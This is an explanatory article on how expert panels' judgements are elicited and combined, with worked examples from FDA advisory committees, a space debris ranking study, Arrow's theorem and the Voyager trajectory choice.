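# Expert elicitation and voting in high-stakes technical decisions

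## What an expert panel does and how its judgements are combined

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges, on a technical question that the available data do not settle. The organisers choose a group of experts, called a panel, ask them questions and combine their answers by a vote, an average or a more structured procedure. The panel's members need never meet. Regulators and engineers use expert elicitation when they have to act before the evidence is complete. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to running such exercises, counts it among the few options left in that situation. Morgan, a practitioner, warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

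Suppose a regulator must approve or reject a new device for lowering blood pressure and asks eleven reviewers for advice. Four choices about the panel's design, made before any reviewer speaks, will shape that advice.

- **Who is asked.** Eleven cardiologists would know the patients well and might know little about how the device breaks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, works under a statute on this point. The FDA's *Procedures for Meetings of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2017) require at least two voting members with relevant clinical expertise and at least one who knows the technology. Industry and consumer representatives sit on the panel without a vote.
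- **Which options are listed.** The option list is the set of answers, causes or courses of action that the panel is asked to judge. "Approve" and "reject" make a short one. A reviewer who would approve the device only for patients who cannot tolerate drugs has no entry to vote for.
- **In what form the experts answer.** They can say yes or no, rank the options, or give a probability or a range. Words alone serve badly. Morgan's paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) counts purely verbal statements of uncertainty as inadequate, and one reviewer's "unlikely" may well be another's 20%.
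- **How the answers are combined.** With eleven votes cast, a simple majority is six. If two reviewers abstain, five votes make a majority of votes cast, while a majority of all members still takes six. Rankings need other rules, such as the Borda count, which turns each place in a ranking into points, or a search for the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one-to-one. Probabilities can simply go into an average.

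There is little firm evidence on which choices of method work best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) found that the recommendations on almost every choice lacked empirical support. Much of panel design therefore rests on reasoning about how panels can go wrong.

### Judgements of fact and decisions

How likely the device is to injure a patient within a year is a factual question, even if nobody knows the answer yet. Deciding whether to approve the device requires an estimate of that risk and a threshold for how much injury is acceptable in return for lower blood pressure, which depends on values.

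A yes/no vote combines each reviewer's estimate of the risk with their view of how much risk is acceptable. A reviewer who puts the risk of serious harm at 3% and would accept no more than 2% votes no. Another who puts it at 6% and would accept 10% votes yes, despite thinking the device is twice as dangerous. *Scientific Expertise and Risk Aggregation* (Boyer-Kassem, 2019) models the disagreements that survive discussion as differences in risk estimates, thresholds of acceptability or both, and argues that majority rule, which many expert panels use, has significant drawbacks.

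The FDA's device panels ordinarily vote on three questions about a device that needs full premarket approval: whether there is reasonable assurance that it is safe, whether there is reasonable assurance that it is effective, and whether its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The first two are closer to questions of fact, though members must still judge how much assurance is reasonable. In August 2023 a panel voted on Medtronic's Symplicity Spyral, a catheter system that treats high blood pressure through the arteries of the kidneys. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023) records a vote of 13–0 for safety and 7–6 for effectiveness. The members tied 6–6, with one abstention, on whether the benefits outweighed the risks (Medtronic, 2023), and the chair broke the tie by voting "no".

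The tally does not show why members voted no. The panel agreed that the effect in one trial was modest, smaller than that of a single drug, and most members either doubted that it would last or were unsure. A member could have voted no because the benefit seemed too small to justify a procedure, which is partly a value judgement, or because the evidence was too weak to show any benefit. Under FDA procedures, members should vote no when the evidence is insufficient and give that as their reason. A member could also have objected to the description of which patients the device was for, since the panel wanted substantial changes to it but members vote on the description as submitted. The FDA learns some of these reasons by having members explain their votes and by asking those who voted no whether a different description or restrictions on use would have changed their answer.

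A panel that votes separately on each part of a decision can reach a different result than if it voted on the decision as a whole. Suppose a device must be both safe and effective to be approved. Three of the eleven reviewers think it is both, four think it is safe but ineffective, and four think it is effective but unsafe. If they vote on each criterion, the panel finds the device safe by 7–4 and effective by 7–4, so the regulator approves it. If they vote directly on approval, the same reviewers reject it by 8–3. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It arises without any reviewer changing their mind or making a logical error, because the first procedure counts how many reviewers think the device meets each criterion, while the second counts how many think it meets both.

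One solution is to ask the panel only for its estimates and let the official responsible for the decision set the threshold. The regulator then doesn't get the reviewers' views on what risk is tolerable, which it may well want, but it does get numbers that someone can later check.

### Checking probabilities against events

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many devices a 20% chance of recall, about one in five will be recalled. Calibration is important, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use.

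The Brier score measures how far probability forecasts are from what actually happened. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the score for one question as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

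In a hypothetical example, three forecasters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, judge the same ten devices, two of which are later recalled. Ana gives every device the overall recall rate. Ben and Chloe both suspect the same four devices, including the two that are later recalled, and clear the other six.

| Forecaster | Four suspect devices (two recalls) | Other six devices (no recalls) | Calibrated? | Mean Brier score |
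|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Ben | 50% | 0% | Yes | 0.100 |
| Chloe | 90% | 0% | No | 0.164 |

Ana is well calibrated but cannot tell which devices are more likely to fail. Ben can, and he has the best score. Chloe picked out the suspect devices just as well as Ben, but she gave a 90% probability of failure to a group in which only half failed. Because of this overconfidence, she ranks slightly behind Ana.

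The squaring also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is p and states f can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can change just the second term, which is zero only when f equals p. If the score used plain distance instead, a forecaster who believes 30% would do best, on average, by saying 0%.

A yes/no vote gives no probability to score in this way. When a panel does give probabilities, they cannot be scored until the outcome is known, and for a rare accident or a sea level far in the future, that may take too long to be useful.

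### Averages and medians

The most common way to combine probabilities is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average: w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where each p is one expert's probability and the weights w add up to 1. Equal weighting gives each of n experts a weight of 1/n, while performance weighting bases the weights on the experts' results on test questions. The same formula works on whole probability distributions, and the pool keeps an outcome possible if at least one expert with a positive weight thinks it is. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted.

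The rule used to combine judgements can decide the outcome. The AXA Foundation's *Combining Risk Assessments for Optimal Group Decisions* describes an example of Boyer-Kassem's in which a committee may authorise a pesticide only if the health risk is below 5%. Four experts put the risk at 4% and the fifth at 14%. If they vote, the pesticide is authorised by four to one. If their estimates are combined in an equally weighted linear pool, the result is 6% and the pesticide is rejected. The median, which the example leaves out, is 4% and would also lead to authorisation.

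Neither answer is right in general. If the fifth expert has misread a table, the median is the better choice because it limits the effect of the mistake. Raising that expert's estimate from 14% to 90% would leave the median unchanged but increase the average to 21.2%. But if the fifth expert is the only one who has noticed a real hazard, using the median discards the most valuable estimate. With unequal weights, the pesticide passes only if the fifth expert's weight is below one tenth, so the dispute over the risk becomes a dispute over how much to trust that expert.

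Averaging improves on individual estimates because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the true complication rate is 20% and two experts say 10% and 30%, their average is right. If they say 25% and 35%, their average of 30% is ten points too high, which is worse than the first expert's estimate.

The gain from averaging depends on how far the experts' errors differ. If each of n experts has a typical error σ (strictly, a root-mean-square error) and any two experts' errors have a correlation ρ, the typical error of the equally weighted average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For example, if eleven experts are each typically off by ten percentage points and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is typically off by about three points. At a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.4 points, and adding more experts of the same kind would never bring that below 7.1. Using the median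 instead limits the effect of one extreme answer, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

### When a majority is likely to be right

The corresponding result for votes is older, and is now known as the Condorcet jury theorem after the French mathematician and philosopher who published it in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters' chances of being right are statistically independent. Under those conditions, the probability that a majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

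If eleven reviewers are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly six, seven and so on up to eleven of them are right, which is about 75%. With 101 such reviewers, it is about 98%. But if each of the eleven is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, less often than any single member.

Equal competence matters too. If one member of a three-person panel is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time. A regulator that knew which member was best would do better to ask that person alone.

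Real panels violate the assumption of independence more plainly than any other. A secret ballot stops reviewers from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent, because they have read the same trial report and learned the same methods. A report that misleads one reviewer will probably mislead the others.

A small change to the example shows how relying on the same report limits a panel. Suppose the trial report is sound three times in four, and each reviewer is right with probability 0.7 when it is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. Each reviewer is still right 60% of the time overall, as before, but the majority on a panel of eleven is now right about 71% of the time, and on a panel of 101 about 75%. No panel, however large, can be right more often than the report is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes more generally that larger groups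 can still be more reliable, but rejects as untenable the idea that huge groups become infallible.

Measuring how far experts' errors overlap takes many questions with known answers, more than most human panels face. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer thousands. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to build a varied panel from the best models.

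*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a majority vote of fifteen models with the models' individual answers. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. The paper attributes the vote's weaker result to shared errors, since on average 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. Shared errors probably explain much of the result, but the vote also gave weak and strong models equal weight. The best model is also easy to identify only after the answers are marked. Human specialists who trained in the same departments and rely on the same few studies are also prone to shared errors, though to a lesser degree.

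Discussion gives each panel member evidence and arguments that only others had, which can improve every individual judgement. But members then rely on more of the same sources, so any errors that remain are more likely to be shared. A senior or forceful colleague may also sway the rest for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

The Delphi method is meant to let experts exchange reasons with less influence from rank. They answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and arguments, and then answer again, over two or more rounds. Their answers often move closer together, but because they have all seen the same summary, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had not seen it.

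## Ranking dangerous space debris under different voting rules

The rule for combining rankings can decide the outcome, as it can with probabilities. In *Identifying the 50 statistically-most-concerning derelict objects in LEO*, McKnight, Witner and colleagues (2021) collected lists from eleven teams of experts, each ranking the 50 abandoned objects in low Earth orbit (LEO) that worried it most. They published every list, which makes the effect of the voting rule easy to check. In *Most-concerning derelict objects in LEO*, Laruelle, Silva and Deschamps (2025) recounted the lists under two eighteenth-century principles. The original count put object 22566 first, the Borda count puts 22220 first, and majority votes between pairs of objects favour 27006.

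### Eleven lists and 273 objects

Low Earth orbit holds nearly 1,300 massive derelict objects, mainly spent rocket stages and dead satellites, together weighing over 2,000 tonnes. A collision between two of them would scatter fragments through orbits that working satellites use, and debris above about 700 km stays up for decades or centuries. Laruelle and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that five to ten objects must be removed each year just to keep the situation stable. Removing one of the biggest would cost roughly $10–20 million, so someone has to decide which objects to remove first.

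The teams comprised 19 experts. The European, French and Japanese space agencies took part, as did the Chinese Academy of Sciences and LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit. Most teams estimated how likely each object was to collide with another and how much harm the collision would do, using different methods. LeoLabs added up the collision probabilities of the close approaches it had observed, weighted by the size of the objects. Hugh Lewis of the University of Southampton simulated the next 1,000 years 220 times. A Russian team, Baranov and Grishko, favoured heavy objects that a single spacecraft could visit in turn using little fuel.

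The teams were answering different questions. The study was meant to identify the objects that pose the greatest risk to working satellites, or whose removal would reduce the risk the most, which may not be the same objects. Some teams focused on near-term safety and others on the state of the orbits centuries from now.

Each of the eleven teams filled in a truncated ballot, which ranked 50 objects and left off the rest. Together, the ballots named 273 different objects. Of these, 175 appear on only one list, 22 appear on at least six, and one, object 22566, appears on all eleven. A truncated ballot doesn't distinguish between an object that a team would have placed 51st and one that it considered harmless.

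Laruelle and colleagues take the overlap between lists as a sign of strong agreement, since the teams were choosing from a catalogue of thousands. Some of the overlap probably has a simpler cause. McKnight and Witner, who give the same company as their address, share 32 of their 50 objects, whereas Witner's list and the European Space Agency's share only five. The French agency built its index partly from the European agency's index and partly from one by the Italian researcher Alessandro Rossi, and both of those also produced lists of their own. (The French list nevertheless shares only 15 objects with each.)

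### Four ways to count the ballots

The recount compares four scores for each object x.

- **Number of lists.** A(x) is the number of teams that list x, wherever they place it.
- **Borda count.** A team that puts x in place p gives it 51 − p points, so first place earns 50 points and fiftieth place earns one. A team that leaves x off gives it nothing. B(x) is the total.
- **Copeland score.** Object x beats object y if at least six of the eleven teams either rank x above y or list x and leave y off. C(x) is the number of objects that x beats. The maximum is 272, and an object that reaches it is the Condorcet winner.
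- **Original rule.** McKnight and colleagues multiplied the first two scores: D(x) = A(x) × B(x). An object in 41st place on five lists gets 10 points from each, 50 in all, and a final score of 250.

The same eight objects are in the top eight under the Borda count, the Copeland score and the original rule, but in a different order each time.

| Object | Number of lists | Borda count | Copeland score | Original rule |
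|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,566 | **11** | 368 | 267 | **4,048** |
| 22,220 | 10 | **371** | 264 | 3,710 |
| 31,793 | 10 | 350 | 266 | 3,500 |
| 26,070 | 10 | 347 | 267 | 3,470 |
| 16,182 | 10 | 333 | 261 | 3,330 |
| 20,625 | 10 | 330 | 266 | 3,300 |
| 27,006 | 8 | 360 | **272** | 2,880 |
| 23,705 | 9 | 318 | 262 | 2,862 |

(Laruelle and colleagues print a Copeland score of 256 for 20,625. The ballots give 266, which also fits the fourth place that they assign it.)

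Object 27,006 has the most unusual ballots. Four teams ranked it first, and others placed it second, fourth, ninth and 29th, but three teams left it off their lists. It ties for only twelfth place by the number of lists it appears on. Yet it beats each of the other 272 objects in a one-to-one comparison, including 22,566 and 22,220, both by seven teams to four. Object 22,566, the winner under the original rule, also loses to its other main rival, 22,220, by six teams to five.

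The original rule favours object 22,566 because it counts twice how many lists an object is on. The Borda count is already the number of lists multiplied by the object's average points per list, so the original score multiplies that average by the *square* of the number of lists. Object 27,006 averages 45 points on eight lists, so it scores 64 × 45 = 2,880. Object 22,566 averages about 33.5 points but is on eleven lists, so it scores 121 × 33.5, or about 4,050.

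McKnight and colleagues use the diversity prediction theorem to justify combining the lists. In the theorem's usual form, the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. The average is therefore more accurate than the typical individual estimate, which is a good reason to combine several models. But the theorem applies to averages of numbers and does not justify multiplying a Borda count by the number of lists.

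Even the Borda count has no single correct version for truncated ballots. Giving unlisted objects zero points treats them as if they were all in 51st place. Another version, which Laruelle and colleagues mention in a footnote, treats them as tied for places 51 to 273, which average 162. An object listed in place p then gets 162 − p points. On the eleven ballots, this version gives object 22566 a total of 1,589 points and object 22220 a total of 1,481, so the winner changes again.

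The teams probably disagreed about 27,006 more because they looked different distances into the future than because some made mistakes. It orbits at about 1,000 km, some 150 km higher than the other seven, and debris at that height takes longer to fall. Of the four teams that ranked it first, three include lifetime in orbit in their formulas and the fourth simulates 1,000 years. Of the three that left it off, LeoLabs gives no extra weight to lifetime above 700 km, the Chinese team's formula has no term for lifetime, and Baranov and Grishko chose partly for ease of retrieval. How much to care about satellites centuries from now is a value judgement, which a voting rule can't settle.

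The choice of rule matters less for a removal programme than the three different winners suggest. All eight objects in the table are nine-tonne Soviet or Russian SL-16 rocket stages. A programme removing five to ten objects a year could bring down all eight within two years, whichever of the three rules it followed. McKnight and colleagues also tried scoring by medians and by another method of combining ranks, and report that the top 25 did not change.

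The voting rule can matter more further down the ranking. Envisat, the European Space Agency's dead satellite, came first on two lists, but five teams, including McKnight's, left it off, and it finished 21st under the original rule. *Experts identify the 50 most dangerous pieces of space debris*, from heise online, reports that a newer list by McKnight's team at LeoLabs puts Envisat second.

### Adding or removing a team

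The Borda counts of the top three objects differ by only 11 points, and a single team can give an object up to 50. Laruelle and colleagues therefore recounted the ballots, first with each team in turn removed and then with each team in turn counted twice.

| Rule | Winner with all eleven teams | Still sole winner with one team removed | Still sole winner with one team counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
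| Borda count | 22,220 | 4 of 11 cases | 4 of 11 cases |
| Copeland score | 27,006 | 6 of 11 cases | 7 of 11 cases |
| Original rule | 22,566 | 9 of 11 cases | 11 of 11 cases |

The count of seven for the Copeland score corrects an error in the published table, which shows 27,006 losing first place when Lewis's list is counted twice. Lewis ranked 27,006 first, so counting his list twice can only help it. 27,006 does lose first place in four cases, when the doubled list comes from any of the three teams that left it off or from the European Space Agency, which ranked it 29th.

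The original rule is the most stable when one team's list is removed, because being on every list gives object 22,566 a ten per cent bonus over any object on ten lists, which outweighs the small gaps in the Borda counts. Object 22,566 loses first place only when the removed list is the only one that left off a close rival. Removing Witner's list puts 26,070 on every remaining list and makes it the winner, and removing the French list does the same for 22,220.

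Stability helps an agency defend its choice, but it is not evidence that the ranking is accurate. A rule that always picked the object with the lowest catalogue number would be even more stable. Collisions between large derelicts are also too rare to show which team or rule ranked the objects most accurately.

### When a losing option changes the winner

The Borda count has another weakness, which Laruelle and colleagues illustrate with five voters and three options. Three voters rank x first, then y, then z. The other two rank y first, then z, then x. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the totals are:

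- x: 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11
- y: 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12
- z: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

Option y wins and z comes last. If z is removed and the ballots are recounted with two points for first place and one for second, x gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points and y gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. Option x now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. Two voters had ranked z between y and x, which widened y's lead over x on their ballots from one point to two.

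Social choice theorists call this dependence on irrelevant alternatives. When it occurs, whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result by adding one that has no chance of winning. In the debris data, Laruelle and colleagues found that deleting any single losing object leaves the winner unchanged under the Borda count, the Copeland score and the original rule, even though object 22,220 leads object 22,566 by only three points on the Borda count.

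The dependence can be useful. A voter who ranks z between y and x may see a large gap between y and x, and the Borda count uses this information, which a one-to-one comparison ignores. But the number of options in between also depends on how many similar options are on the list. Ten nearly identical rocket stages ranked between two objects would add ten points to the gap without adding any information about the danger.

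The same effect can also occur physically with space debris. McKnight and colleagues point out that removing one derelict may reduce the risk from others that could have hit it, so the right order can change after each removal. That is a reason to estimate the risks again each time, or to choose a whole set of objects at once, rather than just delete the removed object from the old ballots.

Comparing objects two at a time by majority vote avoids the problem in the five-voter example, because three of the five voters prefer x to y whether or not z is included. But these majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three experts each list their top two of three objects, and the unlisted object ranks last. The first lists x then y, the second z then x, and the third y then z. Two of the three experts place x above y, two place y above z, and two place z above x. There is no Condorcet winner, and any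 ranking of the three objects must overrule one of these majorities.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that these difficulties have no general cure. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one group ranking that contains no circles. Three further requirements seem modest:

- If every member ranks x above y, the group does too.
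- The group's order of x and y depends only on how the members order x and y, and not on where they place anything else.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions. The Borda count, the Copeland score and McKnight's rule violate the second condition. Pairwise majority voting satisfies all three but can produce cycles.

The theorem shows that each voting rule must fail for some possible set of ballots, but a rule may still work for the ballots a panel actually casts. The debris teams' ballots, for example, produced both a Condorcet winner and a first-place object that stayed first after every deletion. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that all voting rules are equally bad or that a panel's result is meaningless. It also applies only when there are at least three options, so it doesn't cover a yes/no vote on a medical device,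 though that vote may have other faults.

Arrow's conditions leave a larger gap for a panel that judges facts, because they concern whether a group ranking follows consistently from its members' rankings and make no reference to a correct answer. If one object is in fact the most dangerous, the natural test of a rule is how often it picks that object, as in the jury theorem for two options. How well a rule does depends on how the experts err. A rule that breaks the second requirement could well do better on this test than one that respects it, if the extra places in the ranking carry real information.

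The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If all eleven teams had estimated the same quantity in the same units, such as the expected number of fragments from each object over the next century, averaging their estimates would have given a consistent order, because deleting one object would not have changed the averages of the others. This works only if the numbers mean the same thing from one team to the next.

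### Ranking or grading

Laruelle and colleagues argue that grading suits the debris problem better than ranking. A grade can be a number, a label such as "very concerning", or a yes or no. The simplest form of grading is approval voting, in which each voter marks as many options as they like and the option with the most marks wins. Counting how many teams listed each object is close to approval voting, except that each team had to list exactly 50 objects.

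Their best argument is that most of the teams had already graded the objects. They calculated a risk score for each one and then converted the scores into ranks, which hides how far apart the scores were. The limit of 50 objects was also arbitrary, since a team might have found 20 objects alarming, or 200. Satomi Kawamoto's team at the Japanese space agency considered the order of its list unimportant because many objects have to come down anyway, but the Borda count still gave its first choice 50 times as many points as its last.

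With grading, a team also does not have to decide whether an object that is dangerous because of its mass should rank above one that is dangerous because of its crowded orbit. Laruelle and colleagues suggest using the grades to sort the debris into categories such as "extremely hazardous", then attaching a removal cost to each object in the top category. A second vote would decide what to remove within the budget, because two cheap removals may do more good than one expensive one.

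Unlike a ranking, a graded ballot needs a common scale. The debris teams calculated their scores by multiplying different factors in different units, so adding the scores would have let the team with the largest numbers decide the result. Using labels instead of numbers doesn't solve this, because teams may interpret the same label differently.

Approval voting has the same difficulty in a milder form. In the five-voter example, if everyone approves only their first choice, x wins by three to two. If the three voters who prefer x also approve y, y wins by five to three. The voters' rankings are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how dangerous an option must seem before each voter approves it. A coarse scale also produces ties. Six objects each appear on ten of the debris lists, and counting lists can't show which of them should go first.

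### The Voyager trajectories

NASA tried both ranking and grading in 1973, for the mission that became Voyager. Dyer and Miles (1976), in *An Actual Application of Collective Choice Theory to the Selection of Trajectories*, describe how some eighty scientists in eleven specialised teams had to choose among 32 pairs of trajectories past Jupiter and Saturn, with one trajectory for each spacecraft. Only ten teams' ballots were counted because NASA had not yet chosen the eleventh team. Dyer and Miles published the full scores in a chapter of *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, eds., 1977).

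Each team ranked all 32 pairs and then graded them using imaginary gambles. For each pair, the team stated the probability p at which it would be equally happy with that pair for certain or a gamble that gave its favourite pair with probability p and its least favourite with probability 1 − p. A second gamble compared the least favourite pair with a mission that returned no data, which the instructions called the "Atlantic Ocean Special" because Mariner 8 had ended up in the Atlantic. If a team valued its least favourite pair at q, on a scale where no data is 0 and its favourite is 1, the value of any other pair was p + (1 − p)q.

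As with the debris, the voting rules ranked different pairs first. Adding up the ranks, which is equivalent to a Borda count, put pair 31 first with a total of 67 (lower is better), followed by pair 29 with 75 and pair 26 with 75.5. Majority votes between two pairs at a time put pair 26 first. It beat pair 31 by five teams to four with one indifferent, which is a majority of the votes cast but not of all ten teams.

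The order given by the rank totals also depends on irrelevant alternatives. Removing pair 10, which came tenth, lowers pair 26's total to 72.5 and pair 29's to 73, so the two swap places.

The grades provided information that the ranks did not. The cosmic-ray team ranked pair 31 eighth and pair 26 between 17th and 18th, which suggests a large difference. But it graded them 0.90 and 0.87, and its leader said the team could accept pair 26.

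The grades were hard to compare between teams. The radio astronomy team gave its least favourite pair about 0.10, while the cosmic-ray team gave its least favourite 0.80, so the radio astronomy team's preferences counted for far more when the analysts added up the grades. Dyer and Miles suspected that some teams had marked pairs down to gain influence, although fear of losing what might be their only planetary mission could also explain the low values. With the original grades and equal weights, pair 26 came first by 0.889 to 0.887. When the analysts rescaled the teams' grades, pair 31 came first.

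The scientists used these results as a basis for discussion. They met on 22 and 23 October 1973, could not use their general requirements to choose a particular pair, and then asked for the analysis. All nine scoring methods placed pairs 26, 29 and 31 in the top three, which narrowed the discussion considerably. The imaging team disliked pair 29. The radio science team said it preferred pair 26 to pair 31, although it had ranked them equal, and a colleague pointed out that it should have put this preference on its ballot. The group settled on pair 26. Engineers worked that night to improve it for the radio science team, and the next morning the group approved the modified version, which had not been among the 32 options.

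How much the formal analysis contributed is uncertain. Most of the teams believed that they would have chosen the same pair without it, according to the chapter in Bell and colleagues. Dyer and Miles had reason to doubt this, because the project had worked for months with an earlier pair that everyone assumed was satisfactory, and the teams ranked it 28th of the 32. The choice made in 1973 set a standard for designing the spacecraft but left the route open. Charles Kohlhase, who took charge of mission design in 1974, told Rayl (2002), in *The Stories Behind the Voyager Mission*, that his team spent another six to eight months narrowing thousands of possible trajectories to the ones the spacecraft flew.

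## Voting in turn and voting at once on FDA drug committees

Members of the FDA's advisory committees used to vote aloud, one after another, so most of them heard several colleagues vote before their own turn. In 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting. The agency publishes full transcripts of the meetings, so researchers can compare what committees said, how they voted and what became of the drugs under each procedure.

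An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts that the FDA consults about difficult or controversial products. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*, counted 16 to 18 of them advising the agency's drug centre, each with its own field, such as arthritis or heart and kidney drugs. The standard committee has eleven members, mostly doctors or researchers, who serve for four years. One member represents consumers and can vote, unlike the consumer representative on a device panel, but the industry representative cannot. The FDA can add specialists for a single meeting, so the number of voters is usually between six and eighteen and occasionally as high as thirty.

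A meeting takes about a day. The company and the FDA's own reviewers present their data, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses two to six questions that the FDA set in advance, voting on some of them. The votes are advisory. The FDA follows them in most cases, and it consulted its committees less often between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

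### The 2007 reform

Under the old procedure, the chair chose someone to start, and each member in turn stated their name, their vote and usually a reason. In 1999, the first member called on to vote on the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew five years later, said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question" (quoted in Newham and Midjord, 2021, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*).

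Critics of the FDA thought the committees agreed too easily. Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, found that 27 of 50 drug votes between 1998 and 2005 were unanimous, nearly all for approval. Some members voted for drugs they had strongly criticised, and some spoke of pressure to conform.

Since August 2007 members have voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and from 2009 with voting machines. Each member then states their vote for the record and may explain it. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives two main reasons for the change. Early votes might sway later voters, perhaps without their noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. A member who comments while voting might also change how the rest of the committee understands the question.

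A secret ballot would also prevent copying, but the FDA rejected it because it thought the public should be able to understand each expert's opinion and know whose it is. Urfalino and Costa found no one who had proposed secrecy, even among the agency's critics, and suggest that members' financial interests are part of the reason. A secret ballot protects a member from a company that might punish a "no" vote, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest of a member who owns the company's shares, and it hides that member's vote from the public. Votes would also often not stay secret, since 17 of the 38 that Urfalino and Costa examined from the last years of the old system were unanimous, and a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted.

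### More split votes and broader discussion

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (*Management Science*) is the largest study of the reform. It covers 1,091 votes at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016 where committees voted on particular drugs or medical devices. About 45% of the votes were unanimous before the reform and 26% after it. The researchers estimated a smaller fall, from 44.5% to 32.1%, when they compared each committee with itself and adjusted for the type of product, the committee's membership and the wording of the question. About a third of the unadjusted fall therefore reflects other differences between the two periods.

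The researchers also measured how varied the discussions were. They trained software on all the transcripts to represent words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. The words used in each meeting form a cloud of points, and the logarithm of the cloud's volume is the measure of diversity. A committee that discusses a drug's effect on blood pressure, the design of the trial and whether patients will keep taking the pills produces a larger cloud than one that discusses only blood pressure.

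After the reform, the spread of the clouds grew by about 3.3% per dimension on average. It shrank slightly along the five main dimensions and grew along 93 of the other 95. This suggests that members used a wider range of language, but the measure doesn't show whether the extra topics mattered to the decision. Members also addressed 9.9% of questions to a named colleague, up from 8.0%, and shared speaking time more evenly, which also suggests a broader discussion.

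The study attributes these changes to incentives. A member who votes late in a sequence can keep quiet during the discussion and learn from the earlier votes and reasons. If everyone votes at once, a member who wants to know what the others think has to ask before the vote. The committee then hears more sides of the problem and is less likely to vote unanimously. The study estimates that more diverse discussion accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant.

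That doesn't rule out copying, because the remaining effect, which would include any copying, is estimated so imprecisely that it could be zero or as large as the whole fall. Also, no one assigned committees to have broad or narrow discussions, so mixed evidence about a drug may produce both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote.

The discussions may also have improved simply because chairs asked members to talk more widely. In the guidance that introduced simultaneous voting, the FDA also told chairs to encourage a robust discussion and to ask for every member's views before the vote.

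### Drugs that later ran into trouble

The *Management Science* study judged the quality of the committees' advice by following 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had then approved. It counted a recommendation as an error if the drug later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, or if the FDA later required a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label. It treated drugs approved with a boxed warning separately, checking whether the FDA later strengthened the warning.

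| Event after approval | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning, among drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, among drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The fall in withdrawals is based on eleven drugs. If withdrawal had been equally likely in both periods, six or more of the eleven would still have come from the earlier group about one time in ten. The rate of strengthened warnings hardly changed. The case that recommendations improved therefore depends mostly on first boxed warnings.

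Every committee switched at the same time, so none kept voting in turn to serve as a comparison. The researchers acknowledge this. They repeated their analysis using only the three years on either side of the reform, compared meetings led by the same chair, and looked separately at committees where at least three quarters of the experts had served both before and after. The findings persisted in all three checks. But none of these checks can separate the effect of the voting reform from that of another change that came within months of it.

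At least two such changes occurred. The FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules, which the study discusses and adjusts for by including the value of members' declared conflicts. In September 2007 Congress also gave the FDA new powers to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale, and to require plans for managing a drug's risks. The study does not discuss that law, which could have raised or lowered the figures, because the power to change labels makes late warnings easier to impose, while greater caution at approval makes them less necessary.

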